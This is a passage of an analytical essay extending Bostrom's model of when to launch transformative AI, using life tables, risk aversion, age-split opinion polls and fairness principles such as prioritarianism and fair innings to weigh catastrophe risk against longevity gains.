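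One way to estimate α is to ask people which certain lifespan they would find as good as a gamble. Someone with an α of 0.74 would find 15.7 years for certain as good as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. Without risk aversion, the answer would be 20 years. But an answer below 20 could also mean that the person gives a 50% chance too little weight. *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*, a paper by Bleichrodt and Pinto that Bostrom cites, addresses this problem with tests that remain valid when people do not weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. The tests still showed that the value of a lifespan rises less than in proportion to its length. The data also supported the assumption that quality and length of life can be valued separately, which the model relies on when it multiplies the two.

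The estimates shift the date moderately. The delays below are for the shared case with a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch.

| γ | How many times longer life must become to justify a coin flip with death | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40, without discounting | Preferred delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 35 | 6.7 years |
| 0.15 | 2.3 | 21 | 7.7 years |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 14 | 8.4 years |
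| 0.35 | 2.9 | 10 | 9.0 years |

The middle value of γ, 0.26, lengthens the delay by 1.7 years and lowers the risk at launch from 24.7% to 20.6%. It represents only mild risk aversion. At this value, the 55-year-old with 27.7 years left should accept a gamble with equal chances of immediate death and about 71 more years of life. A reader who would refuse is more risk-averse than that and should expect a longer delay to suit them better.

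The function behaves oddly near zero. Because x starts at zero today, as if the person had not lived until now, the first days of remaining life become extremely valuable. With a 20% catastrophe probability that falls by only 0.1% a year, Bostrom's risk-averse person should therefore wait 3.1 days, while a risk-neutral one should launch at once.

A more serious problem is that the model averages over ordinary deaths before it applies the function. It treats a 20% chance of dying during the wait as a certain 20% loss of later years, but treats the launch as a gamble. This makes sense for a large population, in which ordinary deaths average out, but a single person can lose all their later years by waiting as well as by launching. If we apply the function to each possible lifespan instead, the preferred delay with a γ of 0.26 is about 7.6 years rather than 8.4.

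The difference is larger without discounting or any gain in quality of life. Bostrom's method then raises the delay from 9.4 to about 11.7 years, while applying the function to each lifespan raises it only to 9.5. If the prize is very large, a cautious person and a bold one choose the same date, because both want the best chance of surviving the wait and the launch.

Discounting and risk aversion may also overlap. Someone who discounts at 3% a year but is not risk-averse would value 20 years of life 1.74 times as much as 10, and 40 years 1.55 times as much as 20. Those ratios correspond to α values of 0.80 and 0.63, which cover most of the range that Bostrom reports. Some of the risk aversion in the estimates could therefore be impatience. If so, combining those estimates with a 3% discount rate counts the same preference twice and makes the delay too long when life after the launch is no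 better than now.

### From decades to centuries

The estimates concern ordinary lifespans, and a power function extends them to 1,400 years by assuming that every doubling is worth the same proportional gain. This assumption is doubtful even for the lifespans people know. A power function requires people to give up the same share of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, whether they have ten years left or forty. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence for this as mixed. (TTO stands for time trade-off, a method that asks people how much life they would give up for better health.)

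Other functions can give similar answers for short lives and very different ones for long lives. Bostrom tries an exponential function whose value levels off as life gets longer. He sets it to have the same relative risk aversion as the power function at about 65 discounted years, and in the case above it gives a delay of 7.4 years instead of 8.4. Under the exponential function, 1,400 undiscounted years are worth about 6.7 times as much as 40, compared with 14 times under the power function. No one has lived for 1,400 years, so researchers can't choose between the functions by asking people with that experience.

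This uncertainty matters less to someone who discounts at 3%, because 1,400 years then count as only 32.6, or 65 if life is twice as good. But this replaces an extrapolation about the value of a long life with one about the discount rate, which must stay the same for centuries. A 600-year-old might be as eager for the next decade as a 30-year-old is now, or might be tired of living, and present preferences give little evidence either way.

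## How age and health change the ranking

The calculations so far are for a person who has 40 years left on average. According to the Social Security Administration's life table, this is true of an American man of about 38 or a woman of about 43. Someone much younger, much older or seriously ill can rank the same launch dates very differently.

### Sixty, forty or ten years left

The simplest way to represent age in Bostrom's formula is to change only the pre-launch mortality hazard. In the shared case, without discounting, this gives the following results.

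| Average years left without a launch | Yearly hazard | Stopping risk | Preferred delay | Expected years at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13.1% | 12.7 years | 996 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 910 |
| 10 | 10% | 48.3% | 4 months | 701 |

A launch today is worth 700 expected years to all three. At a 50% risk, waiting helps only someone whose hazard is lower than the rate of safety progress. For the person with ten years left, the two are almost equal (10% and 10.5%), so waiting four months gains them less than one year, and they might as well launch at once. Waiting 12.7 years, which suits the person with 60 years left, would reduce the launch's value to the person with ten years left to about 348 years.

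### From a constant hazard to a life table

These delays are too short because the formula assumes the same chance of death every year, whereas the real chance rises with age. A 25-year-old man has 52 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant 1.9% chance of death each year. His actual chance of dying in the coming year is 0.16%, and it doesn't reach 1.9% until he is about 67. He is least likely to die in the early years of the wait, when the probability of catastrophe is falling fastest.

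The stopping rule for a very large prize, m/(m + r), still works if m is the person's mortality hazard at their age at launch. The stopping risk then rises every year while the catastrophe probability falls, and the best launch date is when the two are equal. The calculation for a man who is 50 today follows.

| Years of waiting | His age | Chance of dying within a year | Stopping risk | Catastrophe probability |
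|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.51% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 55 | 0.75% | 6.6% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 60 | 1.13% | 9.7% | 17.4% |
| 13 | 63 | 1.42% | 11.9% | 12.7% |
| 14 | 64 | 1.53% | 12.7% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 70 | 2.29% | 17.9% | 6.1% |

At 63, the stopping risk is 0.0142/(0.0142 + 0.1054), or 11.9%. The catastrophe probability is still slightly higher, so he should wait a little longer. By 64, it is lower than the stopping risk. His best date is therefore between 13 and 14 years away, about twice the seven years under a constant hazard.

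The same method gives the delays below, rounded to the nearest year. The last column shows the person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

| Person | Average years left | Delay with a constant hazard | Delay with the life table | Catastrophe probability at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 25 | 52.1 | 11 years | 24 years | 4.0% | 90% |
| Woman of 25 | 56.9 | 12 years | 27 years | 2.9% | 93% |
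| Man of 50 | 29.9 | 7 years | 14 years | 11.4% | 78% |
| Woman of 50 | 33.5 | 8 years | 16 years | 9.3% | 82% |
| Man of 80 | 8.5 | None | 2 years | 40.5% | 53% |
| Woman of 80 | 9.8 | 2 months | 3 years | 36.5% | 55% |

The correction also changes the headline result. The man of 38 with 40 years left should wait about 18 years, compared with nine if his yearly chance of dying stayed constant. The selfish man of 55 from the coin-flip example should wait about 12 years, which gives him a 74% chance of reaching the world after a successful launch, compared with 50% if the launch happens today. Launching today is best only once a person's yearly chance of dying reaches about 10%, at around age 86 for men and 88 for women.

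If the prize is 1,400 years of life instead of a practically infinite number, the delays grow by about a year at age 25, less than six months at 50 and almost nothing at 80. A 25-year-old woman's current risk of death is 0.061% a year, slightly lower than the 0.071% assumed after a launch, so the medicine would not improve her yearly chance of survival until her late twenties.

Age matters even more when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once under a constant hazard of 2.5%. With the life table, this is still true for a man of 80, but a man of 50 should wait about seven years and a man of 25 about 28. Bostrom's observation that slow progress favours an early launch therefore holds for the old but not for young adults, for whom small improvements are worth the wait.

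The life table applies 2023 death rates to every future year. If mortality keeps falling, people should be willing to wait somewhat longer. The Social Security Administration's *Period Life Tables* include projections for each year to 2100, which would allow a more careful calculation. The table is also based on American data, and people in countries with higher mortality would prefer shorter delays at the same age.

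If the medicine takes time to reach patients, the lag makes no difference to the preferred date when the hazard is constant, but when the hazard rises, a lag of five years has the same effect as being five years older. The man of 50 should then wait 12 years instead of 14, and the man of 80 about five months instead of two years. Even with a launch today, the man of 80 would have only a 35% chance of surviving the launch and living long enough to receive the treatment.

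### Illness and poor quality of life

Life tables average over the sick and the healthy. A man of 80 whose chance of dying each year is half the average for his age should wait five years rather than two. A man of 50 with an illness that makes him ten times as likely to die as other men of his age should wait three years rather than 14, so his interests are close to those of an average 80-year-old. Someone with a terminal illness who expects to live one more year should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to about 90%.

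The stopping rule can give the wrong answer for people whose danger is temporary, because it compares each date only with the dates next to it. Suppose a man of 50 has a 20% chance of dying from an illness in the coming year, and his mortality returns to normal if he survives. The rule favours launching at once when applied to his current hazard. But if he waits 14 years, he has a 63% chance of surviving the illness, the rest of the wait and the launch, compared with a 50% chance of surviving a launch today. An immediate launch is better for him only if his chance of dying in the coming year is above about 36%.

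Illness can also make life worse without making it much shorter. Suppose a man of 25 has a chronic condition that halves his quality of life, and a successful launch would cure it. If he doesn't discount the future, this brings his preferred date forward by less than a year. If he discounts at 3% a year, he should wait 13 years, while a healthy man of the same age who expects no improvement should wait 26. At 80, the same difference in quality shortens the delay only from about three years to two. Poor health that doesn't kill is therefore a stronger reason to hurry for young people than for old people, whose preferred delay is already short.

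Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer earlier dates than people who are comfortable and secure. He says the same of people with higher discount rates, but a high discount rate is a reason to prefer an earlier launch only if life afterwards would be sufficiently better than it is now.

Outsiders can easily overestimate how bad an ill person's life is. Bostrom cites a multi-centre study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time. Giving up no more than one month in twelve implies a quality weight of at least 0.92, so excellent health would make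 each year of these patients' lives at most 9% better. Most of them would have a selfish reason to want an early launch because they may die soon, but hardly any would want one because they find their lives not worth protecting.

### Children and parents

Few people care only about themselves. An 80-year-old man with a 25-year-old grandson might value the young man's survival as much as his own. The best date for him is then the one that maximises the expected number of them who survive both the wait and the launch. That date is about six years away, compared with two if he considered only himself. With three such grandsons, it is about 11 years away.

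Likewise, if the grandson cares equally about himself and his grandfather, his preferred delay falls from 24 years to the same six years. Bostrom thinks such concerns might roughly cancel out, because people love their parents and grandparents as well as their children and grandchildren.

This may be right for a whole population. If people of every age receive the same amount of care from others, family concern changes who speaks for whose interests but not the total weight on each age group. But the concerns need not cancel within one family. A woman of 50 who considers only herself should wait 16 years. If she cares equally about a daughter of 25, she should wait 19. If she also cares equally about her mother of 80, she should wait only about nine, because the mother's prospects get worse so quickly that they affect the date much more than the daughter's do.

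Care may also not be balanced across ages. Small children receive a great deal of it but are too young to hold a view about launch dates that takes their grandparents into account. This imbalance would favour later dates. For friends, Bostrom finds the direction unclear, because the very old have outlived many of theirs and the very young have not yet met many people.

### Other ways to survive until the launch

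If treatments for ageing arrived before transformative AI, their effect on the preferred date would depend on whether they stopped ageing or reversed it. If ageing stopped today and everyone kept their current yearly chance of dying, the man of 25 should wait about 33 years instead of 24, and the man of 50 about 23 instead of 14. The man of 80 should wait only about one year longer, because he would still have the mortality of an 80-year-old. If a treatment reversed his ageing and gave him the mortality of a 50-year-old, he too should wait about 23 years.

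The treatments would also have to arrive while the person is still alive. At current death rates, a man of 50 has an 87% chance of being alive in 15 years, and a man of 80 has a 12% chance. A credible prospect of anti-ageing medicine in the 2040s would therefore give the younger man a good reason to accept a later launch but give the older man very little reason to, so their preferred dates would move further apart.

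Bostrom points out that even people who no longer died of anything could gain from launching eventually, if they were somewhat impatient, safety kept improving and the launch made life much better. In the shared case, with a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, such a person should wait about 14 years.

Cryonics would help the old more directly, provided that it worked. With a 50% chance of revival, the man of 80 should wait about six years instead of two, and the man of 25 should wait 28 years instead of 24. With a 10% chance, the man of 80 should wait about three years. Besides the biology, these chances have to cover whether someone carries out the procedure promptly after death and whether an organisation keeps the person in storage through whatever happens before the launch. A catastrophe would presumably destroy the preserved as well as the living.

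### Speeding AI up or staying alive

Participants in forum discussions disagree about whether a selfish person should support faster AI development. One argument is that a totally selfish person over 50 who puts the risk of catastrophe at around 50% should support it, because they will otherwise probably die within about 40 years. Others reply that transformative AI may be only a few years away, in which case a 50-year-old will live to see it anyway, and hurrying would mainly make it more dangerous.

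Both can be right because they assume different dates. If AI would otherwise launch in 20 years, launching it a year earlier would raise a 50-year-old man's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 74.1% to 75.2%. If it would otherwise launch in five years, launching it a year earlier would lower his chance from 68.4% to 65.7%. Under the assumptions of the shared case, he should want to speed AI up only if he expects it to arrive more than about 14 years from now. For a man of 80, the threshold is about two years.

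Another participant objects that people have options other than speeding AI up. They could work on AI safety, which the participant guesses would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least a few millionths per person. They could also live healthily and avoid dangerous activities, which might raise their chance of surviving until the launch by about one percentage point. The participant thinks both options are much better than acceleration for the vast majority of purely selfish people.

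The argument is convincing for health. If the launch is 14 years away, a man of 50 can raise his chance of living to see it by a percentage point if he reduces his yearly chance of dying by a tenth. To gain as much by speeding up the launch, he would have to bring one that is 20 years away forward by almost a year. Very few people could do that, and bringing it forward by a day would add only about 0.003 percentage points.

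The selfish case for safety work is much weaker. By the participant's own guesses, safety work improves a person's chance of survival by a few millionths, thousands of times less than healthier habits could. Safety work does well in this comparison because it also protects everyone else. Lowering the chance that eight billion people die by one millionth saves 8,000 lives on average. That is a good reason to do it, but an altruistic one. A purely selfish person should look after their health and leave safety research to others, unless they have unusual influence over it.

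In a similar argument between young people, one participant in his mid-twenties considered slowing AI down a great deal for his own sake, since he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. Another replied that an American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, based on 2019 figures. The Social Security Administration's table for 2023 gives 5.0% for men and 2.4% for women. These chances are higher than the one percentage point a person would gain from a 20-year pause that lowered the catastrophe probability from 2% to 1%, an example the two discussed. They are far lower than the 44 points gained in the shared case, where the same wait lowers the risk from 50% to 6%. Youth alone is therefore not enough to justify a long delay. If the risk were 2% today and fell by 10% a year, a man of 25 should wait only about two years.

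### Polls by age

If people followed their calculated interests, the old would be keener than the young to see transformative AI arrive. American polls on the pace of AI do not show this consistently. The clearest support comes from an Associated Press-NORC survey of September 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and people under 30 were more concerned than people of 60 or over (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The shares were 70% of the younger group and 60% of the older (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). The difference is in the expected direction, but most of the older group still thought AI was developing too fast.

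A poll in May had found the reverse. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence AI development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults under 30 said AI development was moving too fast. Among people 65 and over, the share was 79%, the highest of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. A 2025 survey described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) asked whether companies should get AI right even if that slows progress. Among baby boomers, 91% agreed, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

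The wording of the question seems to matter a good deal. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to prefer careful development to rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. A month later, the same pollsters asked whether the use of AI was moving too fast, and Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that older voters were more likely to agree. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that views "don't closely follow age" and that most people wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely.

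AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) has the most detailed published age tables on a choice between speed and safety. The think tank polled 1,007 likely voters in June, asking whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models for serious risks before release.

| Age | Develop quickly | Safety review | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
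| 35–49 | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| 65 and over | 9% | 78% | 13% |

The oldest voters have the strongest selfish reason to hurry, but they were the least likely to choose speed. The 19-point gap between them and the youngest voters is too large to be sampling error. However, the question was about government policy, and a safety review need not delay a launch by years.

Older people don't seem to overlook the medical benefits. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries in the next ten years, compared with 43% of those aged 18 to 29. But better medical research is a much smaller benefit than a cure for ageing, and none of these polls asked people to weigh such a cure against a stated chance that everyone dies. An 80-year-old who says AI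 is moving too fast may have considered that gamble and rejected it, or may be thinking about jobs, scams and data centers.

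## Adding up the interests of everyone alive

The second assessor represents everyone now alive, including the man of 80 who should wait about two years and the man of 25 who should wait about 24 years. The simplest way to combine their interests is to add up everyone's expected years of life and choose the launch date with the highest total. Bostrom says his calculations take the standpoint of "the current world population as a whole". But he assumes an average person with a constant one in 40 risk of dying each year, which greatly overstates the current death rate.

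### The death rate of a population

If 2.5% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people died each year, that would be 205 million deaths, or about 560,000 a day. Bostrom's own figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population.

Both numbers can be right, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. If their death rate stayed at 0.76% a year, they would live another 132 years on average. The rate has to rise, because the group will age and no newborns will join it.

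The formula for the stopping risk, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), still gives the date with the highest total if m0 is the death rate at launch among the survivors of today's population. In the shared case, the result depends on how far that death rate has risen by launch.

| Yearly death rate at the launch among people alive today | Stopping risk | Preferred delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76% (the present rate) | 6.1% | 20.0 years |
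| 1.5% (twice the present rate) | 12.0% | 13.6 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's hazard) | 18.6% | 9.4 years |

The first and last rows are bounds. The delay can exceed 20 years only if the group's death rate falls even as its members age, which would take a large medical advance. It can be shorter than 9.4 years only if the death rate more than triples in less than a decade.

We can narrow the range with Bostrom's two figures. If the death rate starts at 0.76% and rises by a fixed percentage each year, it has to rise by about 3.7% a year for people to have 40 years left on average. The best date is then about 15 years away, when the death rate has reached 1.3%. The average of 40 years may be slightly low because it comes from life expectancy at birth, which includes people who die in childhood, and most people alive today have already survived theirs. With an average of 45 years, the best date is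 about 16 years away.

On these assumptions, about 1.15 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive today would die of ordinary causes during the 15-year wait. The other 7.05 billion would face a 10.3% chance of catastrophe, so on average about 6.3 billion would live to see a successful launch. The average would be 4.1 billion for a launch today and about 6.1 billion for a launch after 9.4 years. As with a single person, the exact date matters little, because any delay between 10 and 20 years gives a total within about 3% of the best.

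The lower death rate also lengthens the delay when people discount the future. If everyone discounts at 3% a year and life after the launch is no better than now, the population's delay is 16 or 17 years, compared with 11.3 for the average person in Bostrom's model. If life after the launch is twice as good, the delay is about 10 years instead of 6.7.

The difference is most striking when safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's average person should launch at once, but the population should wait seven or eight years. Waiting that long makes the total only about 1.5% higher than launching today.

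### A sum, a vote and a yearly recount

The date that gives the most total life-years differs from the average of people's preferred dates. For the man of 25 and the man of 80, the average is 13 years away, but the date with the highest total is about six years away, the same as for the grandfather and grandson who cared equally about each other.

A vote would probably lead to a later date than adding up everyone's interests. The median person in the world is a little over 30. With American death rates, a man of 25 should wait 24 years and a man of 38 should wait 18, so a self-interested voter near the median age would want to wait about 20 years. Death rates rise so steeply with age that the average rate in a population is well above the rate at the median age. Unlike the sum, a vote does not reflect how much the old lose by waiting, because it counts only how many people want to wait longer.

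Another difficulty is that the group of living people keeps changing. A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper asked whether his planner would ever launch. If the best delay under the model is three years today, and people next year still have 40 years left to live on average, the best delay would seem to be three years again.

The delay doesn't repeat in this way if safety improves, because the planner starts the next calculation from a lower risk. But a planner who recounts the living every year still launches later. Suppose births keep the whole population's death rate at 0.76%. In year 15, the planner has new children to consider and postpones the launch by another three or four years. The postponements end after 20 years, when the catastrophe probability has fallen to 6.1% and waiting longer isn't worthwhile even for the younger population.

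Bostrom sees a similar danger if the people who control deployment are always neither very old nor very ill, because each new group of them may have its own reasons to wait. He considers this more worrying when one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing, because otherwise competitors would probably prevent endless delay.

### Priority for the worse off

A prioritarian planner gives extra weight to the years of people who are worse off. Bostrom expects this weighting to favor an earlier launch, because people who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain from it, and because the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds.

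These weights are separate from the idea that an extra year is worth more to someone with few years than to someone with many. Bostrom compares the two ideas to two reasons for giving a hundred dollars to a poor person instead of a rich one. The poor person may get more use out of the money. They may also have a stronger claim to it because they are worse off, even if the rich person would benefit equally because they have just run out of cash and need a taxi home.

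People in poor countries can expect to die sooner on average than people in rich ones, which strengthens the case for hurrying. Bostrom writes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and the poorest nations. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer, but this age difference only narrows the gap in average remaining years and doesn't close it.

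This argument works only if the medicine reaches poor people. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he sets such questions aside in his paper. A prioritarian calculation has to include them. If poor people shared the risk of a launch today but had to wait decades for the medicine, giving them priority could favour a later launch.

In the timing formula, the planner's weights change the effective death rate, because the deaths of people with more weight count for more. Doubling this rate at every date shortens the population's delay in the shared case from 15 years to about 10, while halving it lengthens the delay to about 20. Whether the weights raise or lower the rate depends largely on whether the planner considers the old or the young worse off.

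### Who is worse off, the old or the young?

Bostrom considers four ways a person might be worse off: having fewer years left, having lived fewer years so far, having a shorter life overall, and not yet having had a full life of about 70 years.

We can compare the first three with the square-root rule, which weights a small gain in inverse proportion to the square root of the person's present level. The table applies it to the man of 25, who has 52.1 years left on average, and the man of 80, who has 8.5.

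| What makes a person worse off | Level of the man of 25 | Level of the man of 80 | Who gets more weight | Best delay for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | – | – | Neither | 6 years |
| Fewer years left | 52.1 | 8.5 | The older man, by 2.5 times | 4 years |
| Fewer years lived | 25 | 80 | The younger man, by 1.8 times | 8 years |
| Shorter total life | 77.1 | 88.5 | The younger man, by 1.07 times | 6 years |

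Judging how badly off people are by the years they have left favours an earlier launch. Bostrom finds this view understandable, since being about to fall ill and die seems unfortunate. Using years already lived instead favours a later launch, although he adds that the interests of other badly off people, such as those who are ill, might still favour an earlier date.

Bostrom uses an example to argue against ranking people's claims by how many years they have lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, and both will die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just because he has lived less. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's is stronger because he has less time left.

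He finds total lifespan more plausible, and on this view the two have equal claims. He also expects this view to favour an earlier launch in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates, he argues, people of about 80 will have the shortest total lives, because centenarians have already lived longer and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and he leaves the result open.

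This argument depends on a lot of medical progress. At the death rates of 2023, a man of 50 can expect to reach 79.9 and a man of 80 can expect to reach 88.5, because the older man has already survived years in which many others died. The man of 80 would have the shorter total life only if progress gave the man of 50 almost nine extra years, close to three for every decade he has left. A man of 25 would need more than 11 extra years. Without such gains, the total-lifespan view gives slightly more weight to the young and barely changes the date.

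A treatment for ageing that arrived without transformative AI would make a larger difference. Bostrom points out that people who died before it arrived would have much shorter lives than those who survived to receive it. A planner who gave more weight to people with shorter total lifespans would therefore prefer an earlier launch than one who weighted everyone equally. But everyone who expected to receive the treatment would have a reason to wait, so its overall effect could be to make the preferred date earlier or later.

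### Fair innings

Health economists have long discussed a different view, on which the young have the stronger claim. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes a "fair innings" as a normal span of health, such as 70 years, to which everyone is entitled. On this view, someone who dies sooner has been cheated, and someone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". The idea concerns a person's whole life, not their condition at one moment, and expresses an aversion to inequality. Williams treats age at death as only a first approximation, because quality of life matters too. He accepts that the view requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

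Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, quote an early statement of the argument, which holds that everyone should have an equal chance to reach the threshold. People who have reached it "have received their entitlement", and the rest of their life is a bonus that society may cancel to help others reach it.

An example they discuss supports the view. A doctor has one dose of a drug that would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. The benefit is the same, but it seems fairer to give the drug to the 20-year-old. Someone who cares about total lifespan can make this choice and still agree with Bostrom about his example of the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old. In Bostrom's example, both people die at 30 without the therapy, whereas here, without the drug, the 20-year-old would live 20 years in total and the other patient 70.

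Adler and colleagues show that prioritarianism supports fair innings. They compare an older and a younger person with the same income and the same chance of surviving at each age. The older person has the higher expected lifetime well-being because they have already survived more years, so an equal gain counts for more when it goes to the younger person. Using American survival rates and incomes, they find that giving a moderate degree of priority to the worse off fits the widely held views that the young should come first when saving lives and that income should make no difference.

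Under the square-root rule, however, the extra weight given to the young shrinks as the benefit grows. Ten more years count 74% more for a 20-year-old than for a 70-year-old, but 1,400 more years count only 11% more. The 50-year age difference between the two patients is small compared with so long a life, so this version of fair innings does little to delay a launch.

Bostrom's fourth view, which he calls the "full cup", has a much larger effect. It holds that a person gains little from living beyond about 70. He distinguishes it from fair innings, which compares a person's lifespan with the normal one. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match, but the full cup's threshold would stay at about 70.

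On the full-cup view, a long life after the launch loses most of its value, although better quality of life would still count. The young could lose the years that matter most in a catastrophe, while the old have little to lose. The planner therefore gives more weight to the young, whose interests favour waiting. Bostrom concludes that the delay would become significantly longer.

A simple calculation shows how much longer the wait could be. Suppose all that matters is whether a person reaches 70. At present death rates, an American newborn has a 78% chance. If a launch today went well, the chance would rise to 95%, so the newborn should accept at most an 18% risk of catastrophe, even if the only alternative were never launching. The average person's limit was 97%. In the shared case, the risk falls below 18% after about ten years, but the newborn should wait for decades because few people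 die young and the launch keeps getting safer.

Bostrom rejects the idea that a long life is like a full cup, to which more years add little. Old age now often brings illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, so people may conclude that years after 70 are worth little when the real problem is their condition during those years. A successful launch would supposedly restore youthful health. He also points to the hospital patients over 80 who would give up very little of their remaining time for better health.

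The reply is persuasive against the claim that later years have no value to the person who lives them. It is less persuasive against fair innings, whose defenders can agree that a healthy 90-year-old has much to gain and still hold that a 20-year-old has a stronger claim. A longer wait would sacrifice some old people's additional years to give the young a better chance of a normal lifespan, which is the kind of sacrifice these defenders accept. If the old would lose centuries rather than a few years, defenders would have to say whether the young's entitlement to a normal lifespan still comes first.

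### A certain massacre with the same expected years

All these ways of weighting people assume that the planner can add up what each person expects to gain or lose. A reader of the forum version objected to this. Bostrom allows that p can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone then gives the same total as one that is certain to kill 97% of people, if survivors live another 1,400 years in both cases. Both come to 42 expected years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have left without a launch.

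The reader expected nearly everyone to find the second option morally reprehensible. Yet that option seems better than the first to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since the survivors could have descendants. So, the reader argued, a person who supports the gamble must be either purely selfish or willing to accept a deal that kills almost everyone to benefit a few.

The reader also tried to remove other differences between the two. Survivors could be picked at random, so that everyone had an equal chance of surviving. If splitting up families seemed cruel, whole groups of relatives and friends could be picked together.

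The objection also applies to lower risks. At the population's preferred date in the shared case, the 10.3% risk of losing 7.05 billion people is equivalent, in expected life-years, to killing about 725 million people for certain, so the planner's total is the same for both.

Bostrom repeated that his simplest model doesn't show a 97% risk to be acceptable, and he gave two further answers. He suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good. He also noted that a random draw gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians. The reader admitted overlooking the second point but did not think it weakened the argument.

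The first answer is weaker because someone in the models decides to launch on a particular day, knowing the risk, which is hard to describe as merely allowing progress to continue. One can still distinguish risking people's deaths from intending them, but a launch known to kill 97% of people as a side effect would seem monstrous too. The second answer has more support, and welfare economists have studied the distinction behind it in detail.

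### Shared risk, equal chances and equal outcomes

The difference between the gamble and the massacre is easier to see with two people who each have a 50% chance of dying.

| How chance decides | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin for both | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A separate coin for each | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A draw that kills exactly one | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row, and each person's chance of dying is the same. But in the first row the two people either both die or both survive, as in a launch that kills everyone or no one, while the last row resembles the massacre. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that for two people with fixed individual risks, a stronger correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, meaning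 more spread out around the same average. Someone who prefers the less spread-out distribution is catastrophe-averse.

Ralph Keeney, in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), showed that a preference for avoiding many deaths at once conflicts with a preference for equal risks. Suppose a planner knows that the first of two people will die and the second will live. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying instead is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. Bernard and colleagues show that the conflict need not arise when people's risks are correlated, because a change that equalises the risks can also make people less likely to die together.

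Everyone has a 97% chance of dying in both the gamble and the massacre by random draw, so equal chances give no reason to prefer either. The three social welfare functions that Adler and colleagues study also rank the two equally. A utilitarian planner adds up everyone's expected well-being. One prioritarian planner applies the extra weight to each person's expected well-being, and another applies it to each of the person's possible outcomes before taking the average. All three calculate a value for each person separately and then add up these values, so whether people die together makes no difference to the total.

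The choice between the two can depend on whether outcomes are equal. Keeney and Winkler, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), distinguish equality in how people are exposed to risk from equality in who dies. One way to include the second kind is to find, for each possible outcome, the equal lifespan for everyone that would be just as good. Under the square-root rule, 3% of people living 1,400 years while the rest die at once is only as good as everyone living another 1.26 years. The gamble gives everyone either 1,400 years or none, so its expected value is still 42 years. Not launching is worth 40 years if everyone would live another 40 years.

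A planner who uses this rule can accept the gamble and reject the massacre, so accepting one doesn't commit a person to the other. But the rule doesn't show that the gamble is worth taking. Under the rule, the gamble beats no launch by only two years, and only because the rule averages a 3% chance of 1,400 years with a 97% chance of nothing. Someone who thinks the possible gain doesn't justify a near-certain end of humanity can reject both options.

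Survivors' grief is another possible difference. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft to choose from, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, a crash leaves hardly anyone to grieve. The massacre would leave about 246 million survivors, most of whom would have lost nearly everyone they knew unless the draw kept families and friends together. By contrast, the US president and vice president do not travel together, because the country needs one of them to survive. Humanity's survival is more like the second case if anyone cares what happens after the present generation.

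### How people judge deaths that happen together

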